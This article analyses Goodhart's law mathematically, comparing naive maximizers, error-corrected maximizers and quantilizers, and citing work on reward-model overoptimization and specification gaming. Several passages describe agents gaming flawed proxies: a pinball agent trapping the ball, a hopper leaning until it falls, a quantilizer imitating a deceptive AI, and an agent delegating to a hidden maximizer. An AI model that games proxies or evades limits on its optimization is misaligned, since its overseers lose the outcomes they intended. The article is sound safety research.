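
Nearly all options above the threshold come from the region around zero, where V keeps its original distribution, so the average V of these options is close to the original average.

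#### Very light-tailed errors

The other theorem requires that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) tends to 0. This means that when t is large, an error above t is very unlikely to exceed t + 1, as is the case for normal errors. If V has no upper limit, E[V | U ≥ t] then grows without limit as t increases, even if V has a very light tail.

Let c be any number. An option worth less than c passes the threshold only if its error exceeds t − c. An option worth more than c + 1 passes if its error exceeds t − c − 1, and as t grows, this becomes overwhelmingly more likely than an error above t − c. Since V has no upper limit, some options are worth more than c + 1, and they eventually far outnumber the options worth less than c among those that pass. The average value of the low options that pass cannot fall as t rises, because a stricter threshold also favours the better options among them. The overall average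 therefore eventually exceeds c. Since this holds for every c, the average grows without limit as t rises.

Thomas and Kwa describe the difference in terms of the most likely explanation for a high score. Under a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of draws that lie at least four standard deviations above the mean also lie at least five above it. A high total therefore most likely comes from some value and some error. With heavy tails, one component most likely supplies nearly all of the total. Which component does so depends on the tail of the error relative to that of V, as a few standard combinations show.

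| True value | Error | Posterior mean as the score grows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | Normal | Rises in proportion to the score |
| Normal | Laplace | Levels off |
| Normal | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the prior mean |
| Power law | The same power law | Stays at half the score |
| Power law | Normal | Approaches the score itself |

In the fourth row, an option with a very high score is worth half its score on average, because it is equally likely to be worth nearly the whole score or nearly nothing.

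#### What the limits leave out

E[V | U ≥ t] is the average payoff for an agent that picks at random among all options that score at or above a threshold. It can be much lower than the posterior mean at the threshold. In the contamination example, options that score exactly 5 are worth 2.33 on average, while options that score 5 or more are worth about 0.12, because most of them have bad errors. A corrected maximizer with the right error model would choose an option with a score near the peak of the posterior mean curve, so catastrophic Goodhart does not apply to it.

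We can also learn little from the limits about any particular range of scores. The bad errors in the contamination example are normal, so their tail is light enough for the optimistic theorem to apply, and true value grows without bound in the limit. But the posterior mean gets back to 2.33 only at a score of about 23,300. Of the options the agent is likely to see, those scoring above 8 are nearly worthless.

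Research on organizations has produced a closely related result. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, simulated an industry of 50 firms in which half of new firms have high skill (1) and half have low skill (0). A firm's performance is its skill plus luck, which stays constant throughout its life. Each period, new firms replace the worst-performing 10%. When luck was normally distributed, the share of highly skilled firms rose over time. When luck followed a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails, the share rose at first and then fell back towards 50%.

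They also proved that as the performance threshold rises, passing it stops being informative about skill if and only if luck is long-tailed. The share of highly skilled firms above the threshold then returns to one half. Long-tailed luck that exceeds a very high level c almost certainly exceeds c + 1 as well, so one extra unit of skill hardly improves a firm's chance of passing.

| Performance threshold | Highly skilled share, normal luck | Highly skilled share, Cauchy luck |
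| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 76% | 67% |
| 2 | 87% | 63% |
| 5 | 99% | 55% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 53% |

When the simulations redrew luck in every period, the share of highly skilled firms kept rising even with Cauchy-distributed luck. Survivors had to pass many separate tests, and the early, easy ones remained informative about skill. This suggests a practical defence for an agent that can measure its options repeatedly with independent errors, because it can learn more from several moderate thresholds than from one extreme score. Repetition does not help if the same mistake affects every measurement.

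Kwa and colleagues found a similar divide for a method that developers use to train language models. The method trains a language model to get high scores from a reward model, a learned model whose scores serve as a proxy for the quality of outputs. It also penalizes KL divergence, which measures how far the language model's distribution of outputs has moved from the original. Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of real reward models' score distributions.

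If errors are heavy-tailed and true values are light-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and almost no divergence from the original model, yet are no better than it. One such policy raises the probability of scores above some high level t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average score. Its divergence is roughly (c/t) × log(1/P(U > t)), where P(U > t) is the original probability of a score above t. This shrinks to zero as t grows, because the logarithm grows more slowly than t when the tail is heavy. If true value and error are instead both light-tailed and independent, and true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty on divergence makes the optimal policy's average true value grow without limit.

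### When the error depends on the true value

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, praised the use of mathematics in a review of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* but found its assumption of independent errors implausible for most applications. People usually choose a proxy because it correlates with the goal in ordinary circumstances. In other circumstances, it may be unrelated to the goal or even negatively correlated with it. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but they would not in a world with far more lifelike replicas than humans. An expert may judge ordinary research proposals well and still misjudge one that contains superhumanly clever manipulation.

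Thomas and Kwa acknowledge the problem. They expect ambitious plans to have more variable true values and larger errors, because such plans have bigger effects and are harder to evaluate. They add that dependence between true value and error could sometimes help, since some very good proposals, such as formal proofs, are easy to check.

*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* shows that when errors are independent of the true value V, selecting for a high score U never does worse on average than a random pick. For any fixed error x, requiring U ≥ t means requiring V ≥ t − x, which can only raise the average of V. If the errors depend on V, selection can do worse than a random pick.

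If the proxy's error is not independent of the true value, selecting for a high score can do worse than picking at random, even if the proxy is unbiased for every true value. Suppose half of all options are worth 1 and have no error, while the other half are worth −1 and have an error of +10 or −10 with equal probability. The errors average zero in both groups, and a random option is worth 0 on average. But every option that scores above 1 is worth −1. The appendix gives a more extreme example in which the average true value falls without limit as the threshold rises.

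Light tails alone don't guarantee unlimited value either. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, V is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 if V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre options with large errors. The paper gives the limit of E[V | U ≥ t] as 0, but it should be 1, because a higher V within the noisy group still makes it easier to pass the threshold. The corrected example still supports the paper's point, since selection gains at most one unit of value in the limit, while independent errors with equally light tails would allow unlimited gains.

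Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study two kinds of dependence in detail. They distinguish four possible outcomes as the threshold rises:

- No Goodhart: among the selected options, scores stay correlated with true value, and average true value rises to its maximum.
- Benign: the correlation fades to zero, but average true value still rises to its maximum.
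- Weak: average true value stays below some level short of the maximum.
- Strong: average true value falls to its minimum.

They first let value and error be jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. For a high threshold m, the average true value of the selected options is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

If the true value has a larger variance than the error, this grows without limit regardless of the covariance. The correlation between score and value among the selected options shrinks in proportion to 1/m, so the outcome is benign. They therefore conclude that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both tails are light.

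That conclusion relies on their variance condition, which guarantees that a + c is positive. If the error has the larger variance and is strongly negatively correlated with the true value, a + c can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so each extra point of score lowers the expected true value by a quarter of a point. Kosoy describes this situation, in which the proxy and the goal point in opposite directions. Bayes' rule can handle it because an error model can include the dependence between values and errors. Given these numbers, a corrected maximizer would pick the option with the lowest score.

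In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other case, the true value V is light-tailed (exponential with mean 1), the error is heavy-tailed, and low-value options tend to have the largest errors. If the errors were independent of V, the average true value of the selected options would fall back to its ordinary level of 1. Here it falls to 0, the lowest possible value, which makes this a case of strong Goodhart.

A lighter error tail speeds up the decline in this example, the reverse of what one might expect from the theorems for independent errors. The options that score above 100 are worth about 0.0001 on average if P(X > x) falls like 1/x², and about 0.000001 if it falls like 1/x³. With the lighter tail, only options with even lower true values have much chance of an error that large.

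## What a quantilizer guarantees without an error model

All the corrections so far start from a probability distribution over errors. A quantilizer's designers need only a reason to believe that the proxy does not overrate options by much on average under the base distribution γ. They don't need to know which options it overrates.

In the basic setting, the proxy U never underrates an option. The true value is V = U − c, where the cost c is unknown and never negative.

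### Drawing from the top of the base distribution

To build a q-quantilizer, rank the options from the highest proxy score down, and stop once their base probabilities add up to q. Call the score at that point t. The quantilizer then picks option a with probability

- γ(a)/q if a scores above t,
- zero if a scores below t.

Options that score exactly t share whatever probability is left, in proportion to their base probabilities.

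For example, a 10% quantilizer might choose among four plans:

| Plan | Score | Base probability | Base probability divided by q | Quantilizer's probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 8 | 4% | 40% | 40% |
| C | 5 | 15% | 150% | 50% |
| D | 2 | 80% | 800% | 0% |

The quantilizer's average score is 6.7, compared with 2.77 for the base distribution. With q = 1, it would imitate the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it ends up choosing the best-scoring option that has any base probability. MIRI describes quantilization as a way to give a precise meaning to "satisficing", which is choosing a good enough option instead of the best one.

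### The cost bound

A quantilizer gives no option more than 1/q times its base probability. This is true by definition for options above the cut-off t. It also holds for options at the cut-off, because the options that score t or more have a total base probability of at least q, so the probability left for those scoring exactly t is at most 1/q times their total base probability.

Now multiply both sides of p(a) ≤ γ(a)/q by the cost c(a), which is not negative, and add up over all options:

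expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under γ.

A 10% quantilizer therefore has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and a 1% quantilizer at most 100 times. The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the cost's distribution or on how cost relates to true value. The bound holds even if costs are heavy-tailed and fall entirely on the highest-scoring options, a combination that is disastrous for a naive maximizer.

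*Embedded Agency* compares quantilization to picking at random from a large heap of apples containing one rotten apple. The pick is very likely to be safe, whereas an agent that optimizes as hard as it can might choose from only the bad apples.

The bound limits the cost, but it doesn't guarantee that the quantilizer will do better than the base distribution. Suppose plan A has a hidden cost of 100 and the other plans have none. The average cost is 1 under the base distribution and 10 under the quantilizer, the maximum the bound allows. After subtracting these costs, the average value is 1.77 under the base distribution and −3.3 under the quantilizer. The naive maximizer, which always picks plan A, gets −90.

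### Why no other rule with this bound scores higher

Any rule that keeps its expected cost within 1/q times the base distribution's, for every cost function, must obey the same cap on probabilities as the quantilizer. If the cost is 1 on a single option a and zero on everything else, the base distribution's expected cost is γ(a) and the rule's is p(a), so p(a) can be at most γ(a)/q. The same argument applies to every option.

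The best an agent can do under this cap is give the top-scoring options as much probability as it allows, then move down the ranking until the probabilities add up to 1. To prove it, take any threshold t. A score U is never more than t + max(U − t, 0), so

E_p[U] ≤ t + E_p[max(U − t, 0)] ≤ t + E_γ[max(U − t, 0)]/q.

The last step uses the cap. If t is the quantilizer's cut-off, both inequalities become equalities for the quantilizer, because it never picks an action scoring below t and gives every action scoring above t the full probability γ(a)/q. So no other rule under the cap can have a higher average score.

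Financial mathematicians use the same inequality to measure risk. *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures* (Ang, Sun and Yao, 2015) proves it for conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. A quantilizer's average score is the corresponding average over the best few percent of scores.

### Choosing q for the worst case

Taylor's adversarial interpretation of quantilization determines q, which the cost bound leaves unspecified. Suppose the agent knows only that the average cost under γ is at most k. It picks a rule for choosing options, and then an imagined adversary sees the rule and assigns costs within that limit to do as much damage as possible. The agent wants the rule with the highest average value in this worst case.

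The adversary does the most damage by putting the whole budget on the option whose probability the rule has raised most relative to γ. If that option's probability is 1/q times its base probability, the expected cost is k/q. Since the quantilizer has the highest average score of all rules that never exceed this ratio, the agent only has to choose q to maximize

guaranteed value = average score of the top fraction q − k/q.

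In one example, 100 equally likely options have scores evenly spaced from 0.005 to 0.995, roughly a uniform distribution on [0, 1], and k = 0.02.

| q | Average score | Worst-case cost | Guaranteed value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 5% | 0.975 | 0.40 | 0.575 |
| 1% | 0.995 | 2.00 | −1.005 |

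The last row shows the naive maximizer. The top option has a base probability of only 1%, so it could have a cost of 2 without raising the average cost above 0.02.

The agent can find the best q by starting with only the top option and adding options in order of score. Each addition raises the guarantee as long as the new option scores higher than the current guarantee. With 20 options the guarantee is 0.80, and the next option scores 0.795, so the agent stops at 20.

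At the stopping point, the cut-off score equals the guaranteed value. Since the quantilizer's average score is t + E_γ[max(U − t, 0)]/q, its guaranteed value is

t + (E_γ[max(U − t, 0)] − k)/q.

This equals t exactly when

E_γ[max(U − t, 0)] = k.

The agent therefore solves this equation for t and sets q to the base probability of a score above t, which guarantees an average value of at least t. For scores uniform on [0, 1], the left-hand side is (1 − t)²/2, so t = 1 − √(2k) and q = √(2k). With k = 0.02, this gives t = 0.8 and q = 20%.

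No other rule can guarantee more than t. Suppose each option's cost is max(U − t, 0). This uses exactly the budget k, lowers every score above t to t, and leaves the rest unchanged. No option is then worth more than t, so no rule can average more than t.

The best q depends on the distribution of scores as well as the budget. If the scores had a standard normal distribution and k were still 0.02, t would be about 1.66 and q about 4.8%. A few options would then score far above the rest, so narrower selection would be worth the extra risk.

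If the budget is large enough, the best q is 100%. In the example with four plans, k = 1 gives t = 1.77, which is below every score, so the agent should imitate the base distribution. At the other extreme, an agent facing the 100 options should take the top one if k is no more than 0.0001. An agent that can decline to act should decline if t is lower than the value of doing nothing.

### Why the draw has to be random

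The levelling cost, max(U − t, 0), would not alone give the agent a reason to randomize. In the example with 100 options, it subtracts 0.195 from the top option and 0.005 from the twentieth, leaving both worth 0.8. A Bayesian who believed in exactly that cost would be indifferent among all 20 options above the cut-off, and could always pick the top one.

But an agent that always picks the first option is safe only if it is right about the cost. The same budget could fall entirely on that option and make it worth about −1. Under the 20% quantilizer, a cost of 2 on any single option matters only one time in 20, so it lowers the average by 0.1. Randomizing helps because the agent doesn't know where the costs are. An agent with a trustworthy error model has that information, so it may not need to randomize.

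The adversary must also assign the costs before the draw. If it could see which option was drawn and then give that option a cost of 2, the quantilizer would lose 2 every time.

The guarantee applies to the average over possible draws, so a single draw can still turn out very badly. The quantilizer might pick the one option with a cost of 2, and drawing it at random would not reduce that cost.

### When the proxy also underrates some options

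The guarantee still holds if the proxy underrates some options, provided that k limits the average of the overestimates alone. The agent can treat every underrated option as having zero cost, because doing so can only understate the option's true value.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, studies a weaker assumption, that k limits only the average error under γ. The proxy can then greatly overrate some options if it underrates others enough to compensate, so whether quantilization works depends on how far the proxy can be wrong in each direction.

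| Limits on the proxy's error | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Underrates by at most b, no limit on overrating | Quantilize | Average score − k/q − b(1 − q)/q |
| Overrates by at most b, no limit on underrating | Maximize or imitate γ | The larger of (top score − b) and (average score under γ − k) |
| No limit either way | Imitate γ | Average score under γ − k |

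When the proxy can underrate options by at most b, the agent can add b to every score. The adjusted proxy never underrates an option, and its average overestimate is at most k + b, so the earlier derivation applies with k + b in place of k. With scores uniform on [0, 1], k = 0.02 and b = 0.06, the best q rises from 20% to 40%, and the guaranteed value falls from 0.80 to 0.66. Once b reaches 0.48, the best q is 100%, so quantilizing offers no better guarantee than imitation.

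If the proxy overrates any option by at most b, an agent that maximizes it loses at most b. A quantilizer with q below 100% leaves out some options, and the proxy may have underrated exactly those while overrating every option the quantilizer chooses from by the full b. The quantilizer then loses as much as the maximizer but starts from a lower average score. Carey's theorem for this case states that no rule can guarantee more than either the maximizer or the imitator. This cannot be right when their guarantees differ, because the rule with the larger guarantee exceeds the other's. The proof supports the weaker claim that a mixed rule's guarantee is at most a weighted average of the two, which is enough to show that it cannot exceed the larger one.

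If errors have no limit in either direction, any departure from the base distribution γ can be disastrous. Suppose the top 20 of the 100 options are each worth 1,000 less than their scores, and the other 80 are each worth 250 more. These errors cancel under γ, so its average true value equals its average score, 0.50. The 20% quantilizer picks only from the top 20, so its average true value is 0.90 − 1,000. Larger errors in the same pattern would make the loss arbitrarily large.

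This problem underlies one of Taylor's worries about quantilizers. Ordinary actions may have enormous long-term consequences, some very good and some very bad, through chains of events nobody can follow. The expected harms and benefits of ordinary behaviour could both be huge and still roughly cancel out. A quantilizer might keep most of the harms, or even multiply them, without keeping the benefits. MIRI likewise says in its summary of Taylor's paper that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

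The danger exists only if the proxy is related to those hidden consequences. If an action's score carries no information about its long-term effects, selecting for high scores doesn't change the average long-term effect, and costs and benefits still cancel. But the agent cannot determine from the cost bound whether the two are related. When the average cost is very large, a bound of 10 times that cost gives almost no reassurance.

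### Limiting correlation instead of cost

More recent work replaces the limit on average cost with an assumption about correlation. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares the policy that a reinforcement learning agent learns, by trial and error for rewards, with a trusted reference policy. It finds that penalizing the agent for straying from the states and actions that the reference policy visits provably improves the unknown true reward.

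Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, turn this into a worst-case problem much like Taylor's. The adversary can choose any true reward that has a correlation of r with the proxy under the reference policy. Scale both rewards so that they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under that policy. If the new policy has an average proxy reward of m, its true reward exceeds the reference policy's by at least

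r·m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²).

Here χ² measures how far the new policy departs from the reference policy. It is the squared ratio of the new policy's probability to the reference policy's, averaged over the reference policy, minus 1. For a q-quantilizer making a single choice, χ² is 1/q − 1.

The 20% quantilizer from the earlier example has m = 1.39 and χ² = 4. If r = 0.9, the formula guarantees an improvement of 0.62 standard deviations over the base distribution. If r = 0.7, the guarantee is slightly negative, so the quantilizer could do worse than the base distribution.

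This approach tolerates errors in both directions, because fixing the standard deviation of the true reward limits how large offsetting gains and losses can be. It also changes which rule is best. In a single choice, the rule that maximizes the formula generally still randomizes, but it raises an option's probability gradually with its score, whereas a quantilizer's probabilities jump from zero to γ(a)/q at the cut-off.

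Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than the earlier method in five test environments. But they find no protection in situations that the reference policy never visits, because a correlation measured under that policy gives no information about rewards there. A quantilizer avoids this problem in a single choice because it never picks an option with zero base probability. An agent that did pick such an option would have no guarantee under either approach.

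Carey notes that this also rules out some popular compromises between imitation and optimization. For example, an agent might maximize the proxy score plus a bonus for options that are common under γ. If it picks a single option from a continuous range, that option has zero probability under γ, and its possible harm is unlimited.

### Quantilizers in three simulated tasks

Carey also tested quantilizers on three standard reinforcement learning tasks with deliberately flawed proxies:

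- In Mountain Car, a car between two hills has to reach a finish line. The proxy rewarded being far to the right, and the maximizer stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to move forward without falling. The proxy rewarded leaning forward at the ankle, and the maximizer leaned until it fell over.
- In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's own score. The designer was assumed to dislike one trick, trapping the ball between two bumpers where it could bounce indefinitely, and the maximizer used it.

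The base distribution came from people playing the games, with 901 attempts at Mountain Car, 3,835 at Hopper and 380 at Video Pinball. To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked the attempts by proxy score and trained a neural network to imitate the best ones. He compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the attempts and a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

The quantilizers achieved higher true reward than the maximizer in all three tasks, but they beat plain imitation only in Hopper. There, the 1% quantilizer was substantially better than imitation, while quantilizers with a larger q were barely better. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. According to the abstract, quantilization outperforms baselines on these tasks, but the maximizer is the only baseline it outperformed in all three.

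The results also did not closely match the theory. Quantilization worked best in Hopper, but only Video Pinball met the conditions for a guarantee, because its hidden penalty could lower the true reward but never raise it. Carey points out that the quantilizers had only a sample from the base distribution and only approximated the top fraction of it. Small samples make this worse, since the top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games, which is very little for a network to learn from.

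### Finding a safe base distribution

Someone still has to supply the base distribution and a value for k or q. *Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions come from and how to estimate the average error. It describes q as a knob that seems to improve performance as the designer turns it, while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

Underestimating k can cancel the benefit of quantilizing. In the example with 100 options, an agent that believes k = 0.02 sets q to 20% and expects to average at least 0.80. If k is really 0.1, the guarantee is only 0.40, the same as for imitation. If k is 0.2, the quantilizer could average −0.10, while imitation still guarantees 0.30.

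Designers also can't reliably estimate k by observing actions drawn from the base distribution. Suppose one ordinary action in a million has a catastrophic hidden cost of 1 million. That action adds 1 to the average cost, but a sample of 1,000 actions would have a 99.9% chance of not including it. A 1% quantilizer would choose it with a probability of up to 1 in 10,000, which could add as much as 100 to the quantilizer's expected cost.

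A generative model, such as a language model trained on human text, is a natural source for the base distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers asking such a model how a good person would accomplish a task, sampling many answers and keeping the best, which approximates a quantilizer. The model might still imitate someone who mistakenly believes they are good. Asking what unusually capable people would do would improve the answers but add new dangers, such as imitating a brilliant biologist whose invention has terrible side effects.

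According to the post, stronger selection makes this worse because it favours answers that are less likely under the base distribution. A very small q might select answers in which the model imitates a deceptive AI pretending to be a helpful human expert. The post concludes that quantilizing adds little to the underlying model, since making the quantilizer more powerful also makes it more dangerous. One reader replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that do not imitate people at all, when the base distribution is safe and the task needs only mild selection.

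If the strength of selection is measured in bits, or halvings of the set of options, each additional bit also doubles the bound on expected cost. A 1% quantilizer supplies fewer than 7 bits of selection, but it can multiply the expected cost by 100.

### Many decisions in a row

MIRI's summary also warns that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The cost bound applies to one decision, and the bounds for separate decisions can multiply.

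Suppose an agent picks two numbers between 0 and 1, one after the other, and is scored on their sum. The base distribution is uniform. A 12.5% quantilizer that treats each pick separately always chooses two numbers above 0.875. The base distribution produces such a pair one time in 64, so if all the cost falls on those pairs, the quantilizer's expected cost is 64 times that of the base distribution. If the agent instead quantilizes over whole pairs, it draws from the pairs that add up to at least 1.5, and its expected cost is at most 8 times that of the base distribution.

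Quantilizing each decision separately is safe if the total cost is the sum of the individual decisions' costs, because the 1/q bound then applies to each one. It fails when harm comes from a combination of choices. Taylor's example is a trading program that decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share, with both choices equally common under the base distribution. Quantilizing at most doubles the probability of each choice. But if another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and later runs them as a program, a long enough sequence could spell out the code for a dangerous AI, which ordinary trading would almost never produce.

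Quantilizing over whole sequences restores the bound of 1/q, but the agent then gets much less improvement per decision. Sequences in which each of 10 decisions falls in the top half of the agent's options have a total probability of about one in 1,000 under the base distribution. A 10% quantilizer over sequences would therefore choose one of them with a probability of at most about 1%.

Repetition also affects whether a quantilizer remains one. An agent told to find a good enough solution might build a maximizer to do it. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will tend to avoid this if such delegation is very rare under the base distribution. If delegating has a one-in-a-million chance under γ, a 1% quantilizer would delegate with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. But if it faced 10,000 separate decisions, and delegating always ranked near the top, the chance that it would delegate at least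 once would be about 63%. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve the quantilization algorithm when it improves itself or builds new agents.

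## The argument that a good error model makes quantilization redundant

An agent with a good error model can do at least as well as any quantilizer by simply choosing one option. The argument for this has five premises:

1. The agent has a joint probability distribution over the options' true values and proxy scores.
2. The distribution deserves trust, so posterior means are right on average.
3. The measure of a way of choosing is its expected true value.
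4. The agent can find the option with the highest posterior mean.
5. The errors do not depend on how the agent chooses.

A quantilizer picks at random, so once the scores are known, its expected value can't exceed the highest posterior mean among the options it might pick. This holds for any q and any base distribution, and the quantilizer does strictly worse than the best option unless all the options it might pick have the same posterior mean. The agent can ignore options that the base distribution rules out, so for this comparison the error model only has to be right about the options the quantilizer might pick.

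*AISC team report*, from an AI Safety Camp project, began as a plan to study variations on the quantilizer, based on the idea that uncertainty about goals gives an agent a reason to optimize less hard. It concludes that uncertainty gives no such reason if the agent has ideal beliefs, meaning beliefs that include everything it knows about the goal and the proxy.

### Three agents with a million options

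The earlier contamination example, in which 1% of options have errors with a standard deviation of 100 instead of 1, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose there are now a million options, all equally likely under the base distribution.

About 10,000 of them have bad errors, and the highest score among those averages about 385. The naive maximizer takes the option with that score, which is worth 385/10,001, or about 0.04.

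The corrected maximizer picks an option with a score near 5, where the posterior mean peaks at 2.33. Among a million options, one almost certainly scores within 0.01 of the peak, so the maximizer receives about 2.33.

A quantilizer that ranks by raw score receives the average true value of everything above its cut-off t. Let Q(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z, and let φ(z) be its density. Then, to a close approximation,

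q = 0.99 × Q(t/√2) + 0.01 × Q(t/100),

average true value = [0.70 × φ(t/√2) + 0.0001 × φ(t/100)] / q.

| q | Cut-off score | Share of the pool with bad errors | Average true value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.84 | 5% | 1.19 |
| 5% | 2.39 | 10% | 1.34 |
| 3% | 2.76 | 16% | 1.38 |
| 2% | 3.06 | 24% | 1.35 |
| 1% | 3.62 | 49% | 1.05 |
| 0.5% | 5.00 | 96% | 0.11 |
| 0.1% | 128 | 100% | 0.02 |

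The best quantilizer sets q at about 3% and gets a value of 1.38. An option at the cut-off is then worth as much as the average option in the pool. A larger pool would add options worth less than the average, and a smaller one would lose good options while keeping nearly all the bad errors. The value falls sharply when q is below 1%. An agent would need the error model to know that 3% is the right setting, and with that model it could get 2.33 instead.

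Part of the quantilizer's shortfall comes from not ranking options by posterior mean. If the 1% quantilizer did so, it would draw from scores between about 3.3 and 5.9 and receive 1.86 instead of 1.05. The remaining gap of 0.47 comes from drawing at random from the pool instead of taking the best option in it.

The quantilizer isn't safer here either. The corrected maximizer's pick has about a 4% chance of being worth less than zero, mostly because its score might be one of the meaningless ones. The 3% quantilizer's pick has about a 9% chance.

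*AISC team report* has a similar example with safe actions, whose scores track their true values, and unsafe actions, whose scores don't. An agent that knows which actions are unsafe can avoid them. In the pool of a million, an agent that could identify the bad errors would benefit a lot, because it would take the action with the highest reliable score, about 6.9, and receive a true value of about 3.44.

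### What the agent has to know

The example gave these agents the exact error distribution. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth describes the usual situation, in which people use a proxy because the true value is too complicated to write down or measure. An error model requires beliefs about whatever the proxy leaves out, even though it doesn't require writing down the true value in full.

In one of Neth's examples, true value is happiness plus beauty, and limited resources keep 2^happiness + 2^beauty to at most 20. The proxy counts only happiness. Starting from 3 units of each, which is worth 6, an agent that maximizes the proxy ends up with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. An agent that knew the resource limit and knew that beauty counts would choose about 3.32 units of each, for a total of 6.64. The proxy is never higher than the true value in this example. It equals the true value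 when there is no beauty and is too low otherwise, so an agent that only looked for overestimates would miss the problem.

Having a distribution isn't enough if the distribution is wrong. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* describes two situations in which Demski would accept the case for maximizing. In one, the true utility function is drawn from the agent's distribution, and the distribution covers everything that could count as evidence. In the other, the distribution captures someone's exact subjective uncertainty. Demski thinks a real system will be in neither situation and will have to rely on a prior that is merely good enough.

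*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing a proxy for average accuracy doesn't supply that trust. Its simplest model has finitely many possible states of the world, and training guarantees only that the agent's values differ from human values in at most a fraction β of them. The agent's values count as catastrophic if ever stronger optimization for them is certain to drive human value to its lowest possible level. Cross and colleagues prove that if humans regard no state as perfect, some catastrophic set of values passes the test whenever β allows even one wrong state.

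Their example is a railway junction where an agent controls two switches. Humans value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one causes a crash. An agent that agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1.0 is wrong about only one setting, but it will choose that setting. With ten switches there would be 1,024 settings, and an agent that was wrong about one would disagree with humans on less than 0.1% of them.

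Cross and colleagues take this as a reason for designs that limit optimization, such as quantilizers. Whether a quantilizer would help at the junction depends on its base distribution. If all four settings are equally likely under that distribution, a 50% quantilizer causes the crash half the time. If the distribution comes from human signallers who cause a crash one time in 10,000, the same quantilizer causes one at most twice in 10,000 times.

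The theorem shows that a catastrophic proxy can pass the accuracy test, but it doesn't give the probability that training will produce one. A corrected maximizer needs that kind of probability, and passing the test doesn't provide it.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar recommendation from a different model. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause catastrophe, and that a safe objective would need an impractically large amount of information about human preferences. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold that is no higher than the average result of the best policy chosen in complete ignorance.

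Marklund and colleagues' agent is not a corrected maximizer, because its objective can't use what the agent learns about its environment. An agent that knew the correct joint distribution of preferences and environments, and updated on everything it learned, would do at least as well on average as the best ignorant policy, because it could always choose that policy. Its performance would therefore not be catastrophic by their definition. So their result doesn't contradict the redundancy argument, but it suggests that the distribution the argument assumes would be very hard to get.

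### Goals other than expected true value

Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, gives a general condition for when a lottery can be better than every option in it. Write W for whatever measure a person uses to judge options and lotteries. Randomizing can't help if W is convex, meaning that for any two choices A and B and any probability r,

W(A with probability r, otherwise B) ≤ r × W(A) + (1 − r) × W(B).

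Expected value always meets this condition with equality, but a worst-case guarantee doesn't meet it. In the earlier example with 100 options and an average cost of at most 0.02, each of the top 20 options guarantees about −1 or less on its own, while choosing among them with equal probability guarantees 0.80. Someone who cares about the guarantee for its own sake can therefore prefer the quantilizer without making a mistake about expected value.

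The same thing can happen when several parties each need to benefit from a decision. *In Defense of Randomization*, by Bonassi, Nishimura and Stern, describes two research funders who can afford an experiment only together. Each believes that a different measurement would be informative. By its own beliefs, each funder gains 0.26 from its preferred measurement and loses 0.1 from the other, so neither measurement is acceptable to both. Choosing the measurement by coin toss is worth 0.08 to each, which is better than no experiment.

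A single agent that is unsure what counts as valuable can face a similar conflict. Suppose two accounts of value are equally likely to be right. One option is worth 10 under the first account and 0 under the second, and another is worth 5 under both. The corrected maximizer is indifferent, since both options average 5, and it would take the first option if that were worth 11 under the first account. In a comment on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski mentions an alternative that raises the value under each account to the power of that account's probability and multiplies the results. This rule would never let the value under one plausible account fall to zero for the sake of another. It can also favour lotteries, but these would be compromises between accounts of value, whereas a quantilizer's draw from the top-scoring options need not be a compromise.

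Quantilization also appeals to people who want a system to be less ambitious or have fewer side effects. According to MIRI, Taylor's paper was about limited optimization when the utility function leaves out things the operators care about. Its example is an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. If a crash counts against true value, and the error model reflects that some profitable plans cause one, the corrected maximizer will take that into account. But if the operators simply want the system to stay close to ordinary trading, the correction doesn't help.

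When the errors have light tails, the correction doesn't steer the agent away from extreme options. Suppose all million options have ordinary errors, with a standard deviation of 1. The posterior mean is then half the score, however high the score is, so the corrected maximizer picks the same option as the naive one. That option scores about 6.9 and has an expected true value of about 3.44, compared with about 1.60 for a 3% quantilizer. An agent that only wants expected true value should therefore pick the highest-scoring option.

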